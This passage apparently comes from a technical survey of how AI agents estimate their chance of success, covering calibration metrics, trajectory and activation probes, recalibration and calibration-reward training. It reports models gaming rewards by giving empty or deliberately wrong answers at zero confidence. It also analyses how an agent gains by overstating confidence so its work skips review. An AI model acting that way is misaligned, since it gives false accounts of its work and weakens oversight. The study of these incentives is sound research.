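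Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Part of the gain in calibration may come from agents succeeding more often rather than judging their own success better. If an agent reports a confidence of 0.9 after every task and its success rate rises from 50 to 85 percent, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.05, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures. A recent model with good calibration but poor discrimination, as on GAIA, could have improved this way.

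Some apparent overconfidence also comes from bad labels. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, calibration improved more than any other metric.

Neither study includes the models of autumn 2026, and there is little evidence from that season. In November, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a frontier model's stated chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. The model stated a mean probability of 0.617 across 87 problems and solved 9 of them, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5 or the 0.09 from always stating the base rate.

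The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems to which it gave a probability of success below 0.7, and 3 of the 9 to which it gave 0.8 or more. Someone who could attempt only nine problems would have done well to choose the nine it ranked highest, even though its probabilities were too high. With so few successes, though, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Open conjectures are also an extreme test, so the size of the gap between predicted and actual success is weak evidence about everyday work.

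Anyone who repeats such a test on a current model can reduce random variation in its estimates by asking several times and averaging the answers. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, averages five estimates per task and checks the average against the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Averaging can't remove overconfidence that all five estimates share.

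### Reading the trajectory

The token probabilities behind an agent's text also provide evidence about its chance of success. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to each candidate. A low probability for the chosen token means that the model could easily have written something else. The simplest method is to average the chosen tokens' probabilities over the agent's last step or the whole trajectory, but an average can hide a few low-probability tokens that decided the outcome.

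Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which turns the token probabilities of a finished trajectory into 48 features. Nineteen describe how confidence changes from step to step, and 14 describe the first and last steps. Ten measure how much the probabilities vary within a step. The last five cover the shape of the trajectory, such as the number of steps and the tokens per step. A logistic model then gives the probability of success:

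p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈)).

The x's are the features, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted to past trajectories with known outcomes. With at most 500 trajectories per benchmark, 48 weights could easily fit noise, so the fit includes a penalty for large weights. One version penalises the sum of their squares, which shrinks them all. The "reduced" version penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of extremely hard expert questions, the reduced version kept about 8 of the 48 features.

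Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks with models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A language model judged most of the answers and agreed with human experts 90 to 95 percent of the time. The table gives the results for three benchmarks, from easy factual questions (SimpleQA) to HLE. The middle method averages the token probabilities of the last step and then recalibrates them with a temperature, as described below.

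| Benchmark | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| SimpleQA | Last step, with temperature | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | HTC, reduced | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | Last step, with temperature | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | HTC, reduced | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
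| HLE | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| HLE | Last step, with temperature | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HLE | HTC, reduced | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

HTC improved both calibration and discrimination on SimpleQA and GPQA. On HLE, nearly all of its gain comes from having learned that the agent usually fails. Its ECE there is low, at 0.031, but its AUROC is only 0.644, barely above the 0.614 from asking the agent. Judging from the scores, the agent probably succeeded on about one HLE task in ten. If so, a forecaster who said 0.10 every time would have an ECE of zero and would match HTC's Brier score of 0.09.

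Something similar happens when a calibrator is applied to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues fitted one on MMLU-Pro, where the agent usually succeeded, and applied it to HLE. Its ranking was as good as that of a calibrator fitted on HLE itself, with an AUROC of 0.645 for both, but the overall level of its estimates was wrong, and ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Both the ranking and the level can transfer between more similar benchmarks. A calibrator fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, compared with 0.082 for one fitted on HotpotQA itself.

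They also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA. It had a lower ECE than a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). They emphasise the ECE, but the Brier score is the better overall measure, and by that measure fitting on 165 GAIA examples worked better than training on thousands from other benchmarks.

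On the seven benchmarks pooled together, the full version of HTC reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. A version using only the five features that describe a trajectory's shape, out of 48, reached 0.783. A likely reason for the higher pooled AUROC is that the calibrator could identify which benchmark a task came from, and so how hard it probably was. A user choosing among similar tasks should expect an AUROC closer to the single-benchmark figures, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.79 for the full version.

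### Reading internal activations

A language model computes token probabilities last, and the earlier steps may contain more information. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (September 2026) tested two ways of predicting success from these activations.

Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) measures how far the activations move between one stage of the agent's work and the next, such as from reasoning to action, and summarises the movements in 28 features. The Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the trajectory, and compresses the average to 64 numbers. Both methods feed their numbers into a logistic model like HTC's.

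The test used three small coding models with public weights on 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries, and 971 short Python programs. Agents had at most ten turns. The last four columns show AUROC.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
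| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
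| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

Mammen and colleagues report that an internal method had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine settings, but that comparison uses the better of two internal methods, ARP and LTD, chosen after the results were known. Separately, ARP had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight settings, with an average gain of 0.06 across all nine, while LTD had a higher AUROC than HTC in only five. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for ARP but weak for LTD.

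ECE would have led to a different choice. After recalibration, the plain token probability had the lowest ECE in four of the nine settings. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, its ECE was 0.002, which is almost perfect calibration, but its AUROC was 0.520, so it was almost useless for telling successful tasks from failed ones.

ARP may also be detecting that a task is hard rather than that an attempt is going badly. Detecting either would help a user decide which tasks to check, but only detecting a bad attempt would help them choose between two attempts at the same task. The test had one attempt per task, so it can't show which ARP is detecting.

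The methods differ in the access they need:

| Source of the estimate | Access needed | Past outcomes needed | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's statement before the work | Ability to send it a prompt | Only for recalibration | Before the attempt |
| Review of the finished work | A prompt and the work itself | Only for recalibration | After the attempt |
| HTC | Probabilities of the tokens in every step | A few hundred | After the attempt |
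| LTD and ARP | The model's activations, in practice its weights | 200 to 1,000 in the test | After the attempt |

Users of a closed model can always ask it for a probability, but they can use HTC only if the developer releases token probabilities. They can't use ARP, though the developer could. It is an open question whether ARP's advantage holds for a large model on tasks that take hours, and few people outside the developers can answer it.

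### Recalibrating the estimates

A forecaster with past estimates and outcomes can fit a map from one to the other. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every estimate by a constant T:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = (1/T) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

With T = 2, an estimate of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3). Changing the temperature never moves an estimate of 0.5, so it can't bring an estimate from above 0.5 to below it. This makes temperature scaling unsuitable for an agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.73 but succeeds 35 percent of the time. This limit probably also explains why temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.436 on HLE for an agent that usually failed.

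Platt scaling adds a second constant, which can move the whole scale up or down:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

With a = 0.5 and b = −1.12, estimates of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.9 become 0.25, 0.35 and 0.49. The method has only two constants to fit, so it can work with little data, but it assumes that the error follows this curve.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher estimate never maps to a lower probability. Suppose an agent estimated its chance of success at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on ten tasks each, and succeeded on 20, 40, 30 and 60 percent of them. The middle two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both their combined success rate. The four estimates become 0.20, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60. The method can correct an error of almost any shape, but it estimates each level from few cases, so it needs more data than Platt scaling.

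Estimating even the average success rate precisely takes a fair number of outcomes. After 35 successes in 100 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.45. A map also applies only to the agent and kind of task it was fitted on, as the move from MMLU-Pro to HLE showed.

Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, built isotonic maps into a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. TrustBench fits a separate map for each agent and each field, such as medicine or finance. At run time it looks up the agent's stated confidence on the map and combines the result with other checks, for example whether a medical recommendation cites a real and recent source. The final score weights the mapped confidence at 0.3 and the checks at 0.7.

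Mapped confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly. Adding the checks cut them to between 10 and 13 percent of their original number. This reduction was measured on actions already known to be harmful. A system that blocked everything would eliminate all of them, so the value of this result depends on how many good actions got through. Sharma and colleagues report that task completion remained high. Using one field's checks on another field's tasks raised the harm rate by 25 to 35 percent.

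TrustBench's score isn't a trust probability. The maps predict another language model's rating of an answer's correctness, informativeness and consistency, rather than how often the agent succeeds. The weighted sum then combines that prediction with check scores that aren't probabilities. If the mapped confidence is 0.8 and every check scores 1, the final score is 0.94, but 94 percent of such actions won't necessarily turn out well. To get a probability, a user would have to fit another map from the final score to real outcomes.

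### What recalibration cannot add

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive a, and isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of two estimates. The first two therefore leave AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties.

Lin and colleagues found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by typing commands. At every step, they asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B for the chance that the whole task would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.293, so it tended to be more confident in attempts that failed. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of estimates, so it replaced almost all of them with 0.11, the share of estimates that came from successful attempts. ECE fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, and the Brier score fell to 0.098, the same as for a constant forecast of 0.11. By ECE alone, this was the best of the four estimators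 they compared on that model, though its recalibrated estimates gave no information about which attempts would fail.

Correcting the level can still reduce the user's loss substantially. On Forecaster C's 40 hard tasks, replacing 0.7 with the true rate of 0.4 would cut the loss from 360 to 200, because the user would then check all 40. To reduce it further, the user would need a better signal of which tasks are safe to accept.

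### Why step confidences cannot be multiplied

The chance that every step of a long task is right is the product of each step's probability of being right *given that all earlier steps were right*. If this probability is 0.98 for each of 20 steps, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.67. A step's average success rate is generally a different number unless the steps are independent.

Lin and colleagues show the difference with a coin. An agent takes two steps, which both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the chance that both steps succeed is 1/2. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each confidence is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the two steps can never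 both succeed. So the product can be too low or too high even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a success rate of 0.9 and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.027 = 0.837. Assuming the steps are independent gives 0.81. The error is small for two steps but grows over a long trajectory.

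ALFWorld lets us measure the error because it includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain to the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. They ran the model Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps. By step 20, the product of the average step success rates was 0.490, but the observed probability of 20 correct steps was 0.622. By step 50, the product was 0.139 and the observed probability was 0.274, almost twice as high.

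Steps succeed and fail together partly because some games are harder than others. Some of the correlation remained among repeated attempts at the same game, which suggests that early mistakes also lead to later ones. The size of the correlation depends on how a correct step is defined. Under the lenient definition, the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistakes was only 0.035, with an interval that barely excluded zero. It was 0.395 when a step had to bring the goal closer to count as correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lenient definition gave no clear result, but the stricter ones again gave positive correlations.

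Errors in the step confidences can matter more than the dependence between steps. If an agent states 0.95 confidence in each of four steps but is right 80 percent of the time, multiplying its confidences gives 0.81, while the true chance that all four steps succeed is 0.41, assuming independence. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. Its ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where wrong answers were measurably correlated, overconfidence on single questions contributed about ten times as much to the calibration error on whole chains as the correlation did.

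Getting every step right is also different from completing the task, because an agent can make a mistake and recover, or make no mistakes and run out of time. In about 60 percent of the ALFWorld attempts that contained an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Only about 10 percent of the attempts with an error succeeded, because the error and recovery had used up steps the agent needed.

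*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Long tasks often have several valid routes, so a single step may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, but the task usually has a definite outcome. This definition needs no multiplication, and a forecaster can check the estimates against final outcomes without labelling any steps. Developers can also use those outcomes to train an agent, rewarding it for accurate estimates.

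## Rewarding an agent for calibrated confidence

The most common training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so training makes guessing more common. The reward is also the same whether the model states a confidence of 0.05 or 0.99, so training doesn't move the stated confidence towards the probability that the answer is correct.

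*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

### Subtracting the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a small change called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

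Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.3, a correct answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.09.

This reward has two properties: the model does best by stating its confidence honestly, and by giving the answer most likely to be right. To prove both, suppose an answer is right with probability p. The average of Y is p, and the expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. Subtracting the loss gives an expected reward of

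p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so an honest report is best for any given answer. That report earns p², which rises with p, so the agent earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly.

The second property depends on the correctness reward. With the Brier loss alone, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for an answer with even odds of being correct and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, achieving a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

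Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic one causes a similar problem, even with the correctness reward in place. An agent that reports its confidence honestly then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. For an answer with even odds this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with confidence 0 earns 0. Any answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being right therefore earns less on average than a deliberately wrong one. A larger reward for correctness shrinks this range but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic term outweighs the reward when p is small enough.

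Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a simple game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. When trained with the logarithmic loss, it gave an invalid answer at a confidence of 0 almost every time. When trained with the Brier loss, it was right 34.4 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from several passages, the model trained with the logarithmic loss did not learn this exploit. It still did slightly worse than the Brier version, with an accuracy of 59.5 percent against 62.1 percent and an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03.

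Models sometimes learn to make deliberate mistakes when trained on ordinary data. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, report that badly designed rewards can lead models to do this on selected questions, and derive general conditions for avoiding it. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the Brier loss is safe only if its weight is no more than 1. With a weight of 2, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average when the model reports its confidence honestly. A deliberate mistake reported with zero confidence earns 0, which is better whenever p is below one half.

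Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to decision thresholds. Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. A reward that averages such quizzes over many values of t encourages both honesty and effort. RLCR's reward is the average that gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t).

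A weakness of RLCR is that it gives thresholds above 0.9 only 1 percent of the total weight. If the true probability is 0.90, stating 0.99 lowers the expected reward by just 0.0081, yet this is the error that matters most when a mistake is far worse than an extra check. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The same overstatement then lowers the expected reward by 0.14. The drawback is that this reward penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, and Tan and colleagues found that rewards of this kind tend to produce less confident models.

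### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. In a separate run, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, and with a classifier, which is a second model trained afterwards to predict which answers were right. "Familiar" results are for new questions of the kind used in training, and "unfamiliar" results are averages over five or six other benchmarks.

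| Training data | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, then classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
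| Mathematics | Correctness, then classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Its overall forecasting improved less. Stating 0.62 for every HotpotQA question would give a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar questions. An ECE of 0.21 is too high for a user who needs to compare stated confidences with a threshold. The HotpotQA model's ranking carried over to these questions, with an AUROC of 0.68, so a user with some local outcomes could correct much of the error by recalibrating. The mathematics model's ranking carried over less well.

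A low ECE can be misleading. The model trained only on correctness stated a confidence between 85 and 100 percent on every question in every benchmark. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because every method happened to get about 90 percent of the answers right there.

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. The benefit on familiar questions was smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23 on those questions and from 0.29 to 0.17 on unfamiliar ones.

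### Training the confidence directly

A proper score can also be used in training without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then reads off the probability it assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The training loss is the average Brier loss across these confidence levels, weighted by their probabilities. It is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Since the training adjusts only the confidence for an answer already given, it does not reward the model for giving a worse answer.

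The results depended heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over four unfamiliar benchmarks, Llama's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13.

A developer can also train the model to state several possible answers with a confidence for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) did this with three answers per question. On medical diagnosis, the ECE of the model's first answer was 0.01, about as good as with single-answer RLCR. On hard HotpotQA questions, it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30 percent of the time.

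When the possible answers are a short fixed list, such as the departments that might handle a letter, a model can output a probability for each one without writing any text. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, point out that a developer who knows the right answers can train such a model directly on a proper score. Training this way has the same optimum as using a reinforcement-learning reward but avoids the noise from sampling answers.

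### Confidence at every step

An agent on a long task needs to update its confidence as it works. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP trained an agent to state, with every action, the probability q that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt ended, each statement received a reward of 1 − (q − Y)², where Y was the final outcome.

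The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld's household tasks. In each of 120 training rounds, the agent attempted each of four tasks six times. Training made an action more likely if the attempt it belonged to did better than the average for that task, and if the confidence stated with the action earned a higher reward than average. Hathidara compared four versions of the confidence reward with a control that rewarded only the correct format.

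Each version added a small term to keep the confidences from all becoming the same. The spread term rewards confidences near 0.5, and the dispersion term rewards confidences that differ from the average on the same task. The balanced versions also give successes and failures equal total weight. In the table below, "early" means the first three steps of an attempt, and the last column is the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence.

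| Reward | Attempts that succeed | ECE | Brier score | Early AUROC | Success, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.689 | 49% |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.708 | 47% |
| Brier + spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.761 | 56% |
| Balanced + spread | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.765 | 61% |
| Brier + dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.790 | 64% |
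| Balanced + dispersion | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.737 | 66% |

ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four versions, without a clear change in task success. Much of that drop came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to attempts that succeeded, while the untrained agent's mean confidence was 0.475. Predicting 0.057 at every step would give an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were equal to that or only slightly better.

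The early AUROC is better evidence that the agents learned something about individual tasks. It rose by 0.05 to 0.10, and all four intervals exclude zero. But each version had only one training run, so the differences between versions may be due to chance.

### Position in the attempt

AUROC over all steps can be misleading because of those long failures. Later steps are more likely to belong to failures, so a forecaster can rank steps fairly well just by counting them. Ranking earlier steps above later ones gave an AUROC of 0.817 on the untrained agent's attempts, while none of the trained agents' confidences exceeded 0.799 over all steps. The early figures matter because step number did no better than chance among the first three steps, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

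Hathidara ran a similar check on agents trained from recorded attempts in three environments: ALFWorld, the text adventure TextWorld, and the simulated online shop WebShop. A simple formula predicted success from only a step's position and the length of the agent's output. The last two columns show the AUROC of the stated confidence after removing what position and length could explain.

| Environment | Trained confidence | Position and length only | Trained, remainder | Untrained, remainder |
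|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 | 0.534 |
| TextWorld | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.479 |
| WebShop | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.509 |

The formula beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. But the confidence contained information that position and length did not, and almost none of this information was there before training.

Training can also weaken other signals. Before training, the average uncertainty in the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. After training, the AUROC of token uncertainty fell from 0.67 to 0.40 on TextWorld and from 0.81 to 0.43 on WebShop. Anyone using an estimator built from token probabilities should therefore refit it after any such training.

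The form of the confidence reward made little difference to ranking. On the WebShop recordings, training with each of six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward. One of the six used the absolute difference |q − Y|, which is not a proper score. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can't show whether that reward distorted the probabilities.

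### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can have a good AUROC even if it cannot tell when an attempt is going wrong. Suppose it succeeds on five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. If it always states 0.8 on the easy task and 0.2 on the hard one, its AUROC over the twelve attempts is 0.83. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it states the same confidence whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

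The earlier test of ARP used only one attempt per task, so it couldn't separate recognising hard tasks from recognising failing attempts. Hathidara measured both. The between-task AUROC replaces each confidence score with the average for its task, and the within-task AUROC compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task. A stricter within-task version also requires the compared steps to be at the same position.

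On ALFWorld, nearly all the improvement was between tasks. In the first three steps, the between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only the largest increase was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. Hathidara had chosen the within-task measure in advance as the main test, and no version of the reward passed it. But only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

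The agents also learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. This is partly because, even when all six attempts at a task fail, the training method still gives a higher reward for lower confidence at every step. The agent therefore learns to be pessimistic about that kind of task from the start.

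The result on TextWorld was more promising but less certain. The within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, and the share of successful attempts rose from 14.6 to 26.2 percent. But an agent rewarded only for the correct format had about the same early within-task AUROC (0.517 versus 0.506), so the confidence reward may not have caused the improvement.

Predicting which attempt at a given task will fail therefore remains largely unsolved. It probably requires training on many tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. These experiments also used only small agents and models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger ones would learn the same things.

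### When confidence earns something extra

The proof for RLCR assumes that the stated confidence affects the reward only through a proper score. Any other payment that depends on it moves the best report away from the truth, and Hathidara's spread term is an example. It adds 0.1 × 4q(1 − q) to the reward, which is largest at q = 0.5. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on q, the expected reward is

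−(q − p)² + 0.4q(1 − q).

Its slope is −2(q − p) + 0.4(1 − 2q), which is zero when

q = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

The best report is therefore 0.14 when success is impossible, 0.5 when the odds are even, and 0.86 when success is certain. At the base rate of 0.057, the best report is 0.18. The agents trained with the spread term had a mean confidence of about 0.16, so the term probably accounts for most of their remaining ECE of about 0.115.

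With the dispersion term, the best report is m + (p − m)/0.6, where m is the average confidence on the task, so the term exaggerates differences from the average by two thirds. It leaves the average roughly unchanged, which is consistent with the lower ECE of about 0.05 in those versions.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds penalties that push confidence down. The model outputs one confidence for its answer and another for its reasoning. When the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to the squared gap between the two. When the answer is wrong, it is proportional to the square of the reasoning confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by giving its answer a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

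On unfamiliar questions, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR, at 0.16 against 0.20 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 against 0.22 with Qwen3-8B. Lower confidence may explain part of the improvement, since RLCR models are usually overconfident on such questions. The Qwen2.5 result fits this explanation, because AUROC stayed at 0.54. But lower confidence can't explain all of the improvement, because the penalty for wrong answers, used alone, gave an ECE of 0.15 even though it leaves p as the best confidence to report.

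Extra payments can also arise without anyone designing them. Suppose reviewers check an agent's work less often when it states high confidence, and checks tend to uncover faults that lower its reward. If this is worth k times q to the agent, its expected reward is

p² − (p − q)² + kq,

and the best report becomes q = p + k/2. With k = 0.2, an agent with a 70 percent chance of success should state 0.8, and one with a 90 percent chance or more should state 1. Doubling both the correctness reward and the Brier loss would halve this shift.

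A user who knows about a constant shift can undo it, and recalibration does so automatically, except where reports have piled up at 1. A fixed cut-off does more damage. Suppose work reported at 0.9 or above skips review, and skipping review adds 0.01 to the agent's reward. Reporting a probability of 0.82 as 0.9 lowers its expected reward by only 0.0064, so the agent gains by overstating. The same is true for every task with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. If those tasks are evenly spread, they will succeed 85 percent of the time. Recalibration can correct the reported 0.9 to 0.85, but it can't recover which tasks were at 0.81 and which at 0.89.

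During training, a developer can avoid this by choosing work for review at random or with an estimate that the agent does not control. But after deployment, the user wants confident work to get fewer checks, since that is the purpose of a trust probability. An agent that keeps learning from its deployment then has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

### Easy tasks and predictable failures

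Even without extra rewards, RLCR changes how much an agent gains from improving its success rate. An honest report has an expected reward of p², where p is the chance of success, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With the ordinary correctness reward, both add 0.1. The smaller reward for early gains is a drawback on long tasks, where agents often start with low success rates. Doubling the correctness reward raises the two gains to 0.13 and 0.27, and honest reporting remains optimal because the added reward does not depend on the reported confidence q.

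The same curve gives an agent that can choose its own tasks a stronger incentive to pick easy ones. A task with a 0.9 chance of success earns 0.81 and one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, so the easy task is worth nine times as much, compared with three times under the correctness reward alone. Developers usually choose the training tasks themselves and compare attempts only with others at the same task, as Hathidara did, which removes this incentive. It returns when an agent picks its work from a shared list and its reward depends on its total score.

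RLCR can also favour a method that succeeds less often but whose outcome is easier to predict. Suppose one method succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the agent can't tell whether it has worked before reporting its confidence. Another succeeds only 50 percent of the time, but the agent can tell. If it reports honestly, the agent states a confidence of 0.6 with the first method and receives an average reward of 0.36. With the second, it states 1 when it has succeeded and 0 when it has failed, and receives an average of 0.5. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares answers whose probabilities are already fixed, while here the agent's choice of method affects how much it will know. Multiplying the correctness reward by more than 2.4 would give the first method the higher average reward.

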